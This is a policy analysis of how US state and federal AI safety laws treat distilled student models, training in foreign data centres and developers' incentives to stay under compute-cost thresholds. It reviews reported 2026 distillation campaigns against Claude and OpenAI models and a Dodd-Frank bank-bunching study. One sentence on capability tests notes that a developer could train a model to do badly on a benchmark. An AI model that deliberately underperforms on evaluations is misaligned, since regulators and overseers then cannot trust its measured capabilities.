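A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the classic form of distillation, the developer runs the teacher and the student on the same text and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. For each token, training tries to reduce this quantity:

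loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × logarithm of student's probability)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. In ordinary training, the student learns only which token came next in the text. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student learns more from the same text.

Outside customers can rarely see a teacher's full probabilities. They can instead collect its written answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and train the student to reproduce both. Answers used this way are a form of synthetic data.

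Epoch AI counts three sources of compute behind a student model: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. Policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, but much of the outputs' value comes from training the teacher. During reinforcement learning, for example, a teacher may generate many failed solutions before producing one that works, while the student can start from the solutions that worked.

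### How close students get, and at what cost

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model compares R1, the teacher, with a student and a similar model trained without a teacher. The company used about 800,000 examples, prepared with R1's help, to fine-tune smaller open models, including one with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. It also trained a Qwen model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples.

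| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student trained on R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

By DeepSeek's figures, R1 and its base model together cost about $5.9 million to train at $2 per chip-hour. About $10,000 of that went to creating R1's training data, which DeepSeek reused to train the student models. Alibaba had paid to pre-train Qwen, the student's base model. The student's fine-tuning cost would therefore exclude the cost of training the teacher and Qwen.

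Compute savings vary a lot between experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and another in which a student used one-fiftieth of its teacher's compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. As with model expansion, most of these results come from small or older models.

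More recent results show that the kind of teacher output used for training also affects the student's performance. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes tests by the AI developer Anthropic on students of its Claude Opus 4.8 model. Students trained on the teacher's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The report gives neither the teacher's score nor the students' cost.

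### What developers reported in 2026

Developers routinely distill their own models to offer customers cheaper versions. In 2026, American developers also accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

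*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the February exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At a hypothetical $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $2.25 million to $6 million, far less than a frontier training run.

The reported numbers grew during the year. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's September disclosures, described one Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported attempts since July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence suggesting that new defences had left distillers with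 90% to 99% less data.

These accusations come from competitors of the companies they name, and counts of exchanges don't measure how much a student model gained. Interconnects notes that a teacher's outputs can make a student worse. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the result depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer obtains and how much compute it has for training. A company with little compute of its own can't train a frontier model, even with millions of good answers.

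### New York's clause, element by element

Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act as passed, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the larger model it was trained from met the main test of more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, and the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The Act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

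In the hypothetical cases below, the original teacher used 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $300 million, unless the table gives another cost. None of the students meets the main test on its own.

| Student | Frontier model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, nearly as capable, trained on the teacher's answers for $20 million | Yes | It meets every element |
| A $10 million student of that student | Probably not | Its immediate teacher qualifies only through distillation |
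| A $90 million student of a $98 million teacher | No | The teacher is below $100 million |
| A $20 million student that learns only from the teacher's scores | Probably not | Reinforcement learning is not usually "supervised" |
| A $60 million student the same size as its teacher | No | It is not "smaller" |
| A $4 million student | No | It is below the $5 million floor |

The clause covers distillation only from a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", which contains the main test. Students qualify under paragraph (b). A developer could therefore try to avoid the clause by training a small intermediate student and using it to teach the final model. New York could argue that the final model was still distilled, indirectly, from the original teacher, but the wording makes this difficult.

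Weaknesses in the main test also affect which students are covered. A teacher built in three $45 million stages counts as costing $45 million, so none of its students is a frontier model by distillation. R1 cost far less than $100 million, so its students would also have been outside the clause.

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on examples with target answers. Copying a teacher's text or probabilities fits that description. In reinforcement learning, the teacher may only score the student's own answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, to grade answers against a set of criteria. If a developer trains first on the teacher's answers and then on its scores, New York could point to the first stage as supervised learning. The developer could reply that the second stage produced most of the student's ability.

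Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text written by a stronger model, which is supervised learning from a teacher's output. But Epoch AI reports that Kimi K2's developer used models to generate whole training environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. A student model trained in such an environment may learn a great deal without copying a teacher's answers.

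The Act does not specify how to measure a model's size. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, while its Qwen student has 32 billion and uses them all. The student is therefore about a twentieth of R1's size by total weights, but almost the same size by weights used per token. Many companies don't publish either number.

"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is even vaguer. The Qwen student scored seven points below R1 in mathematics and nine points below it in science. Lawyers could argue about whether those scores are similar and which tests to use. A student trained only on hacking tasks might match its teacher at hacking but do much worse at everything else, so it could fall outside the definition even if it were just as dangerous at hacking.

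Only compute used in the student's final training run counts toward the $5 million floor, so money spent beforehand on buying answers does not. But if the developer runs the teacher alongside the student to compare probabilities, the teacher's compute arguably counts too. Suppose the student's compute costs $4 million and the teacher's costs $2 million. Running them together would bring the total to $6 million, but if the developer saves the teacher's outputs first, the final run costs $4 million and the student stays below the floor.

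The first draft of the Act included such a cost floor in its definition of a large developer but not in its distillation clause, so even a student model that cost $50,000 to train could be a frontier model. The revision mainly helped large developers, because the New York State Senate's earlier text would have required them to have a safety protocol before deploying even their cheapest distilled models.

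Neither version did much about companies that distill a rival's model. Duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models, so a company whose only frontier model was a $60 million student had no duties. A company training students at $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to pass $100 million.

The clause worked better when a developer distilled its own model. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold but never puts on the market, releasing only the student. Under the RAISE Act, the teacher's cost made the company a large developer, and a student that cost more than $5 million was subject to the duties on deployment. A student that cost less was exempt from those duties unless it met the main test itself. The company might also have "deployed" the teacher by using it to train the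 student, because the Act's exception for internal use mentioned training "the frontier model" but not training another one.

### Proving who the teacher was

A developer that distills its own model should have records of the teacher's cost and the student's training data. One that bought access to a rival's model knows what it paid for the outputs but probably not what the teacher cost to train. The RAISE Act left the assessment of compute cost to "the person doing the training", which for the teacher means the rival. New York would therefore have needed evidence from both companies to prove that the student qualified under the act.

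The rival may not know who its customers are either. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary requests. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account metadata and infrastructure, sometimes with help from other companies. That evidence can link a company to a set of questions, but proving that the company trained a particular model on the answers would also require its training data or testimony from its staff.

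Distillers can also buy old conversations from resellers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks. A buyer may not know which model generated a conversation, and the model's developer may see only a normal customer.

Even government attributions can be hard to match to a specific model. In a September 2026 advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI name 12 American models as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the original V3 and R1. Those two models could only have contributed to later versions, so their inclusion is not evidence that the published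 cost of the original V3 was too low.

If a student model had several teachers, a regulator would also have to decide which one counts. A student might have learned from one model that cost more than $100 million to train and ten that cost less. The clause seems to require only one qualifying teacher, but the student's capabilities must be similar to that teacher's, and a developer could argue that the student learned mostly from the others.

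A state could make proof easier by publishing a list of models that meet the main test, without disclosing their costs. The developer of a student model would then need to know only which models it had used. If the training data included conversations of unknown origin, the law could presume that a listed model generated them unless the developer showed otherwise. This presumption would be hard on companies that bought a dataset in good faith, so it would need an exemption for small amounts of such data.

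### Adding the teacher's cost

Suppose a company trains an $8 million student on answers from the $300 million teacher. If the law adds the teacher's cost, the total is $308 million, which comes closest to counting everything that produced the student. But if 100 companies did the same, the law would count the teacher's $300 million 100 times, for a total of $30 billion. A start-up that spent $20,000 adapting a small model on a chatbot's answers would also have a total above $100 million.

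Dividing the teacher's cost among its users would avoid this. If the company bought 1% of all the tokens the teacher ever produced, it would add $3 million, for a total of $11 million. But that would put the student far below the threshold again, and the calculation would require the teacher's cost and total token output, which its developer probably wants to keep secret. The company's share would also fall over time as the teacher served more customers.

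European regulators take a narrower approach, counting the compute that generates synthetic data. But Pistillo and Villalobos find that the AI Act does not address model reuse, their broader term for techniques such as distillation. Counting synthetic data works reasonably well for a model like phi-4, for which generating data was a large expense. It would add very little for R1's students, because creating their data took about 0.2% of the chip-hours that went into the teacher.

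Adding the teacher's full training cost to the student's makes most sense when the student's developer or an affiliate trained the teacher. That company spent the money and has the records, and it can count the teacher once in its total, as with a shared base model. A rule limited to these cases would count the cost of an unreleased teacher without treating customers who distill from another company's model as big spenders.

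### A lower trigger for students

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two solutions. One is to cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student cost. The RAISE Act did roughly this, but set a minimum student cost. The other is to divide the normal threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to about ten. At a factor of ten, a $100 million threshold would become $10 million for students, regardless of the teacher's cost.

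The second solution would also cover a student of a student and a student of a $98 million teacher. But the tenfold figure is a rough upper estimate, based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers. With the other savings reported above, the trigger could just as well be $40 million (for 60% less compute) or $2 million (for 50 times less). Of the three triggers, only the $2 million one would cover the $8 million student.

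A lower trigger for student models also requires a definition of "student". Many developers now use some synthetic data, so a broad definition would in effect lower the threshold for almost everyone. A narrower definition, such as one that requires at least 20% of the training data to come from a larger model, would encourage developers to stay just below 20%. The percentage also would not track how much the student gained from the larger model, because a small amount of reasoning data can matter more than a large amount of ordinary text.

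Pistillo and Villalobos argue that the burden would be manageable, because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. But they acknowledge that distillation is cheap enough for that number to grow quickly. A team of six built Orca, one of their examples. A lower dollar trigger would therefore bring in some of the small companies the threshold was meant to spare.

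### Testing what the student can do

A capability test avoids both problems, because the regulator does not need to know how the developer trained the model. Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU AI Act lets regulators classify a model as having high-impact capabilities on the basis of indicators and benchmarks, as well as by its operation count. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 similarly covered models that could reasonably be expected to match one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version replaced this test with fixed figures.

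The difficulty is choosing a test and a threshold score. A threshold of 75% on SWE-bench Verified would cover Anthropic's student models trained on full reasoning but not those trained on summaries. Epoch AI points out that scores also depend on which tools a model can use and how long it can reason. A developer near the threshold could test its model with fewer tools or train it to do badly on the test.

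Small developers would have to pay for testing before they knew whether the law applied to them. A low cost floor would help, but a $5 million floor would again exempt the $4 million student model, however capable. It might be better for the regulator to test suspicious cheap models itself, with developers having no duties until it notified them.

A legislature that only wants to regulate big spenders does not need such a test. It can exempt an outside company with an $8 million student model, as long as big developers can't use their own student models to avoid the law.

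### After the 2026 amendment

New York adopted none of these remedies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended RAISE Act removed the distillation clause along with the cost threshold. A student is now a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The teacher's compute doesn't appear to count, because the student has its own weights and is not a modified version of the teacher.

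The amendment closed some gaps in the old clause. A same-sized student, or one that learns only from a teacher's scores, is now covered if its own operation count is high enough, and nobody has to identify the teacher. But a company that trains only smaller students is not a frontier developer, even with billions of dollars in revenue. A large developer remains covered because of its teacher, but it does not have to publish a separate transparency report for a student below 10^26 operations. Under the original Act, a student that cost more than $5 million and was close enough to the teacher in capability would have needed a safety protocol before release.

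## Training outside the jurisdiction

A developer could also train its model in another country. The law might still apply, but a regulator might not be able to get the evidence to show that it does. For example, New York's law may well cover a company that trains a model in Malaysia and sells it in New York, but the invoices and logs that show what the training cost could all be in Malaysia.

### Scope clauses

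| Text | Territorial wording | How it values foreign compute |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as passed | Model "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York | US cloud prices |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | No cost test |
| California SB 53 | No express limit to developers in California | No cost test |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | US cloud prices |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | "Interstate or foreign commerce" | Amounts paid or incurred |

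Under the New York State Senate's scope clause, any one of the three connections is enough. Training abroad removes at most one of them, and possibly none. If researchers in a Manhattan office design the run and choose the data, the state could argue that they partly developed the model in New York, even if the chips were abroad. Once a model is within the original Act, its compute cost includes the whole final run, including any work done abroad.

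California's SB 53 may go further and apply to developers based outside the state, because it does not expressly restrict its scope to those based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Michigan House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) has no territorial clause, and its definition of a large developer covers any "person" that has developed sufficiently expensive models. Neither state has worldwide authority, however. Courts often presume that a state's laws concern events in that state, and under the US Constitution a company must have some connection with a state before its courts can hear a case against it. Selling a model to customers there would usually be enough of a connection.

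The federal bill uses the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" in its definitions of a developer, a foundation model, deployment and AI spending. Foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not show that Congress meant a law to apply abroad. The bill would therefore probably not cover a company that trains and sells its models entirely outside the United States, but it could cover a foreign company that offers models to Americans.

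The same phrase may open a gap in the spending test, because the U.S. House bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese developer that sells its model to Americans but pays a Malaysian company $1.5 billion for compute could argue that this payment was trade between China and Malaysia and doesn't count. The government could reply that the money bought a model intended partly for American customers. An American developer paying the same supplier couldn't make that argument. Removing the phrase from the spending definition would remove the ambiguity, and the definition of a developer would still require a connection with American commerce.

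### US prices for foreign compute

Cheap electricity or chips abroad can lower what a developer pays, but the original RAISE Act and the Michigan bill value all compute at US cloud prices. Suppose a developer rents H100s abroad for 40 million chip-hours at $1.60 an hour, when the US price is $2.95. It pays $64 million, but the run counts as $118 million, as it would in the US.

American developers may soon receive more such offers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centres are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. A developer that negotiated a discount there would save money without lowering its counted cost.

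Under the FRONTIER Act, buying cheaper compute abroad would reduce the spending that counts toward the thresholds. A developer that spends $1.2 billion on AI over three years, including $700 million on compute, would be above the lower spending threshold. If it bought the same compute abroad for 30% less, its total would fall to $990 million, below the threshold. Two companies doing identical work could therefore have different duties because one trained in a cheaper country.

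US prices are harder to apply to chips that American cloud companies don't rent out, such as Huawei's. Such chips would need the same kind of conversion rule as chips that a company designs for its own use.

### Internal use, resellers and open weights

Suppose an investment firm trains a frontier model in Thailand, and only its own staff use it, including traders in Manhattan. Under the original RAISE Act, "deploy" included a developer's own use, except for development and testing, so the traders' use would have been deployment in New York. The New York State Senate's amendment limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties, but the scope clause still covers a model "operating" in the state, a word the Act doesn't define. The firm could argue that the model operates in Thailand, where the servers are, while the state could argue that it operates partly in New York, where the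 traders use it.

If the state is right and the firm's revenue is high enough, the firm must publish a safety framework, file a disclosure statement and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The question does not arise under Michigan's bill, because its main duties do not depend on release. A large developer must consider its riskiest models in its reports, "whether deployed or not".

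A foreign developer might instead license its model to a New York company that resells access to it. The model would then be in use in New York, which satisfies the scope clause, but the main duties would fall on the company that trained it. The amended Act may also let the state penalize the reseller, because it allows a penalty of $1,000 a day when "any person" deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The reseller could argue that only large frontier developers have to file one.

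The developer might also forbid the reseller to serve New York customers. If the reseller ignored the ban, the developer could argue that it had not deployed the model there. That argument would be stronger under the original Act, which required the developer to have made the model "foreseeably" available. But under either version of the Act, the model would arguably be operating in New York, which is enough to satisfy the scope clause.

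A state's AI law may apply to a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights, even if the state can't bring that developer to court. If a New York company runs the weights on its own servers, the model is operating in New York. But the developer may have no customers, staff or contracts in the state, and a website that anyone can visit is usually too weak a connection for a court to hear a case against its owner. The New York company did not train the model, so it has none of the developer's main duties.

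Even when a court can hear the case, a developer with no American assets could ignore a fine, since foreign courts often refuse to collect penalties for another government. An injunction against offering the model would be more useful, because local resellers and hosts that knowingly helped the developer violate the injunction could be held in contempt of court. The original RAISE Act provided for injunctions. The amended Act's section on violations mentions only civil penalties, though the attorney general may have general powers to seek an injunction. The Michigan and federal bills both allow injunctions.

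### Getting records from abroad

A regulator's access to the cost records depends more on who controls them than on where they are. An American court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce documents that the company controls, even if they are in another country. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove that power, although judges should take the other country's interests into account. An American developer that trains in Malaysia therefore can't usually keep its invoices from a regulator by leaving them with a subsidiary there.

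The state's position is weaker if the developer is foreign and has only a sales office in the United States. A court can order the office to hand over its own files, but a sales subsidiary doesn't normally control its parent's training records. The state would have to show that the parent itself does enough business in the country for a court to order it to hand over those records.

If the developer has no American presence, the regulator can't enforce a subpoena abroad by itself and has to ask the other country's authorities for help, for example under the Hague Evidence Convention. That treaty covers civil and commercial matters, and a foreign government may not accept that a case about regulatory penalties qualifies. Many member countries also limit requests for documents before trial. Even a successful request can take months, and customers may keep using the model in the meantime.

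Secrecy laws can conflict with foreign court orders for a developer's records. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer ordered by an American court to produce such data would have to get approval, break Chinese law or defy the court. If it withheld the data, the judge could impose sanctions or assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. Either would matter much less to a developer that was prepared to lose its American customers.

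Cloud companies are an alternative source of records. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 federal law, requires American providers to produce customer records they control in response to a valid demand, even if they store them abroad. This is little help when the providers are foreign. According to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The records of such an arrangement could be spread across three companies, and a regulator might have to identify those companies before it could request anything from them.

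Local customers and resellers are easier to reach. They can show that a developer offers its model in the state and how much they paid for it, but they are unlikely to know what the training cost. The model itself may also provide some evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Knowing the chip would help a regulator choose the right price per chip-hour, but the regulator would still need to know how many chip-hours the training used.

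The amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act require disclosure statements to name three contacts, including one responsible for answering official inquiries. None of the three has to be in the United States or have access to cost records, and neither text has a special procedure for getting records from abroad. A legislature could require a foreign developer to appoint a local agent and keep copies of its cost records in the country as a condition of offering its model there. Refusing to produce them would then be a violation in itself, which the regulator could prove without a foreign government's help. Some developers might withdraw from a small state to avoid the requirement, so it would work better in federal law.

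### Why developers train in third countries

Training a large model abroad is practical, and Chinese companies already do it. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese magazine Caijing, reports that many of them train models in overseas data centres and serve customers from data centres in China. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American export controls. According to Caijing, renting chips remotely was mostly lawful at the time because the controls applied to shipments of chips. Companies could still break the law by using shell companies to hide the customer's identity, or by renting controlled chips without permission while on a US sanctions list.

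The reported motive is access to Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that companies were trying to rent capacity abroad because they feared tighter restrictions on remote use. Two weeks later, The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas compute. The same article mentions low development costs as an advantage of Chinese companies, but not as their reason for training abroad. None of these reports mentions AI safety law as a motive.

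The United States regulates foreign training in another way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to circumvent export restrictions. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to get a licence.

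The rule defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s reach that level. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so any site that could train a frontier model in a few months would be far above the limit. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips over several sites.

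Suppliers are easier to supervise than foreign developers, because they depend on American chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that by 1 December Nvidia had told local partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. But the rule limits who can use the chips and does not measure what a training run costs. It also does little about American developers that train abroad. In Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries where the rule adds licence requirements, it exempts shipments to qualifying American-headquartered companies, as long as the supplier reports them. Those reports could help federal officials estimate how many chips a developer has in a country, but would not show which runs the developer used them for.

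Critics of state AI laws expect developers to also move to escape regulation. The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicts that HB 4668 and a related bill would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to China or other Asian economies. The 2026 cases can't confirm or refute this, since hardly any developer has faced a cost threshold. But under the wording of HB 4668, moving its chips to Asia would not change a developer's status or lower its counted cost. To escape the law, the developer would probably also have to stop doing business in Michigan.

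## Who would gain from staying under a threshold

The argument that developers will game a threshold has four premises: complying with the law is costly, staying under the threshold costs less, regulators are unlikely to notice, and the penalties are small if they do. Together they amount to a simple comparison. A developer gains by staying under, or by falsely claiming to be under, if

C + F > R + p × P

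where C is the cost of compliance, F is the value of the freedom that the law takes away, R is the cost of rearranging the work, p is the probability of getting caught and P is the penalty. For avoidance, which is lawful, p × P is close to zero and the result depends on R. For evasion, R is close to zero, because a false figure costs almost nothing to write down, and the result depends on p × P.

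### What compliance costs

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He used an earlier version of the bill that still required outside audits, so the version that passed should take less work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* quotes official Californian wage figures of $42.67 an hour for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. Even if lawyers worked all 2,810 hours, the first year would cost about $283,000.

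The same article describes a lower official estimate for a proposed federal rule on quarterly reporting by frontier developers. The government expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade groups called this far too low, and one chief executive estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company, though her own company was in crypto payments.

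The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of a heavier set of duties proposed by the European Parliament, including internal and external testing. Its figures add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low numbers, but it assumed San Francisco salaries and five extra staff per model, which raise the estimate. It reports the higher figure as 0.07% of the investment in such a model, but that investment includes buying all the chips. The same figure would be roughly 1.5% of a $100 million training cost.

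None of these estimates includes the developer's lost freedom, which could be worth much more. The RAISE Act as passed prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. If concern about that rule led a developer to delay a model by two weeks, and the model would have earned $1 million a day, the developer would lose $14 million in revenue. The 2026 amendment dropped the prohibition, but it requires privately held large developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, which some investors may dislike.

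### What the fines would deter

The RAISE Act as passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for each later one. The 2026 amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster. The table shows how likely detection must be before evasion costs more than compliance. It assumes that compliance costs $0.3 million at the low end and $1.5 million at the high end, and it leaves out the freedom a developer loses by complying. The amended RAISE Act has no training-cost threshold, so its rows show how fines of that size would work in a law that had one.

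| Maximum fine | Break-even detection rate, compliance at $0.3 million | Break-even detection rate, compliance at $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| As passed, first violation: $10 million | 3% | 15% |
| As passed, later violation: $30 million | 1% | 5% |
| As amended, first violation: $1 million | 30% | None; evasion is cheaper even if detection is certain |
| As amended, later violation: $3 million | 10% | 50% |

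The original fines could therefore deter evasion even with weak enforcement, but the amended ones might not. A developer that got caught would have to comply as well as pay, and a court might treat a missing protocol and an unreported incident as separate violations. The original Act also allowed injunctions, and a month off the market would cost the developer in the earlier example $30 million. But the fines used here are maximums, and a court would probably not impose the maximum over a disputed price per chip-hour. The calculation also assumes that the penalties apply to a developer that wrongly classified itself as exempt.

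Nobody has measured how often regulators would detect evasion of a training-cost threshold, but the rate probably depends on the developer's size. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than ten developers worldwide appeared to have trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations by about the end of 2024. A regulator can know a group that small by name, and would not believe OpenAI if it claimed to be under $100 million. The regulator would have much more trouble telling a $95 million run from a $130 million one.

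### Distance from the threshold

Lawfully avoiding a threshold may cost little more than a legal opinion if a developer can choose the lower of two defensible prices, or justify not counting reinforcement learning as part of the final run. Changing the training itself costs more, and the cost rises with the amount by which spending would otherwise exceed the threshold.

Suppose a developer can move work out of the final run, but each dollar moved adds five cents to the project's cost. If compliance costs $1.5 million, the developer could move up to $30 million of work before the added cost exceeded the savings. With a $100 million threshold, avoidance would therefore save money on runs of up to about $130 million. If compliance costs only $0.3 million, the limit is $106 million. The five-cent figure is invented, but under any similar assumption the incentive applies only to runs within a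 limited range above the threshold.

The largest developers are far outside that band. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for individual training programmes for 2026 frontier models, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. On the same assumption, moving $900 million of work out of a $1 billion run, if that were possible, would cost the developer $45 million and save it at most $1.5 million.

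The companies inside the band are more likely to be start-ups with one large model, or later entrants that reproduce last year's best models for less. A developer would also be in or near the band if it did the cheapest of the runs priced earlier, which uses just over 10^26 operations on B200s in 8-bit arithmetic.

The original Act's $5 million floor for distilled models gave few developers a strong reason to spend less on training to stay under it. Compliance costs of $0.3 million to $1.5 million are 6% to 30% of the floor, but a small company whose only frontier model was an inexpensive distilled one had no duties under the Act. The large labs that did have duties could reuse much of the safety protocol from the model it was distilled from, so staying under the floor saved them little.

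The penalty is a weak deterrent for foreign entrants because it may be hard to collect. If New York had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 10% chance of collecting the fine, a $10 million penalty would have an expected cost of $500,000. A developer with no American assets might therefore not try to stay under the threshold, unless it wants large American customers, which may refuse to buy from a supplier that is breaking the law.

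### Whether the duties are worth avoiding

Supporters of these laws doubt that complying is expensive. Zvi, a blogger who supports the RAISE Act, argues in *RTFB*, his detailed reading of the bill, that it is written to avoid imposing substantial costs. He says that an incident report could be two sentences long, and that most of the affected labs already publish safety protocols, so they would mainly have to add the tests they plan to run. In the amended Act's findings, the New York State Senate similarly describes publishing a safety framework as existing practice among the major developers, though it says not all of them disclose enough. A developer can also meet the amended Act's transparency-report requirement in a system card, which many labs already release with a new model.

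This is convincing for the largest labs, whose additional cost may be close to zero, but less so for a company near the threshold that has never written a safety framework. The developers with the best chance of staying under the threshold may therefore also be the ones with the most new work to do if they cross it.

Some companies evidently think more than paperwork is at stake. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, about the same as the low estimate above for one developer's first year of compliance. But a lobbying group has wider aims, including discouraging other states from passing similar laws, so its budget is a poor measure of what one developer would pay to avoid the RAISE Act.

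### Banks that stay below a limit

Behaviour at other thresholds offers a better test of whether companies avoid modest costs. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act introduced consumer-protection examinations, annual stress tests and a cap on debit-card fees for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, looked for bunching, an unusual cluster of banks just below the limit. It counted each bank with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets once per quarter during roughly five years before and after the Act. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% afterwards. The post found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

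A later rule change makes it more likely that the thresholds caused the bunching. In 2019, regulators replaced a single $50 billion threshold for large banks with a series of thresholds. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, found that bunching below $50 billion then declined, while banks bunched below the new thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past their next threshold.

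Columbia Business School's *Avoiding a Future Bank Collapse* (2023) describes a study that estimated the cost of regulation from how banks bunched just below a size threshold. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the estimate was 0.52% of annual profits, whereas surveys of banks had produced figures of 1.8% and 9.9%. Legislators should probably be equally wary of AI companies' own estimates of compliance costs. But the result also weakens the claim that light duties aren't worth avoiding, because banks changed their size to save about half a percent of profit.

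Most of this was probably real restraint. Banks report their assets every quarter to supervisors who can examine the books, so a bank near the limit has better options than lying, such as growing more slowly or postponing a merger. Restraint may be harder for an AI developer, because training less may leave it with a model that customers don't want, whereas a bank can sell some loans and carry on much as before. There are also far too few frontier developers for a statistical test like this one.

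### French firms with 49 employees

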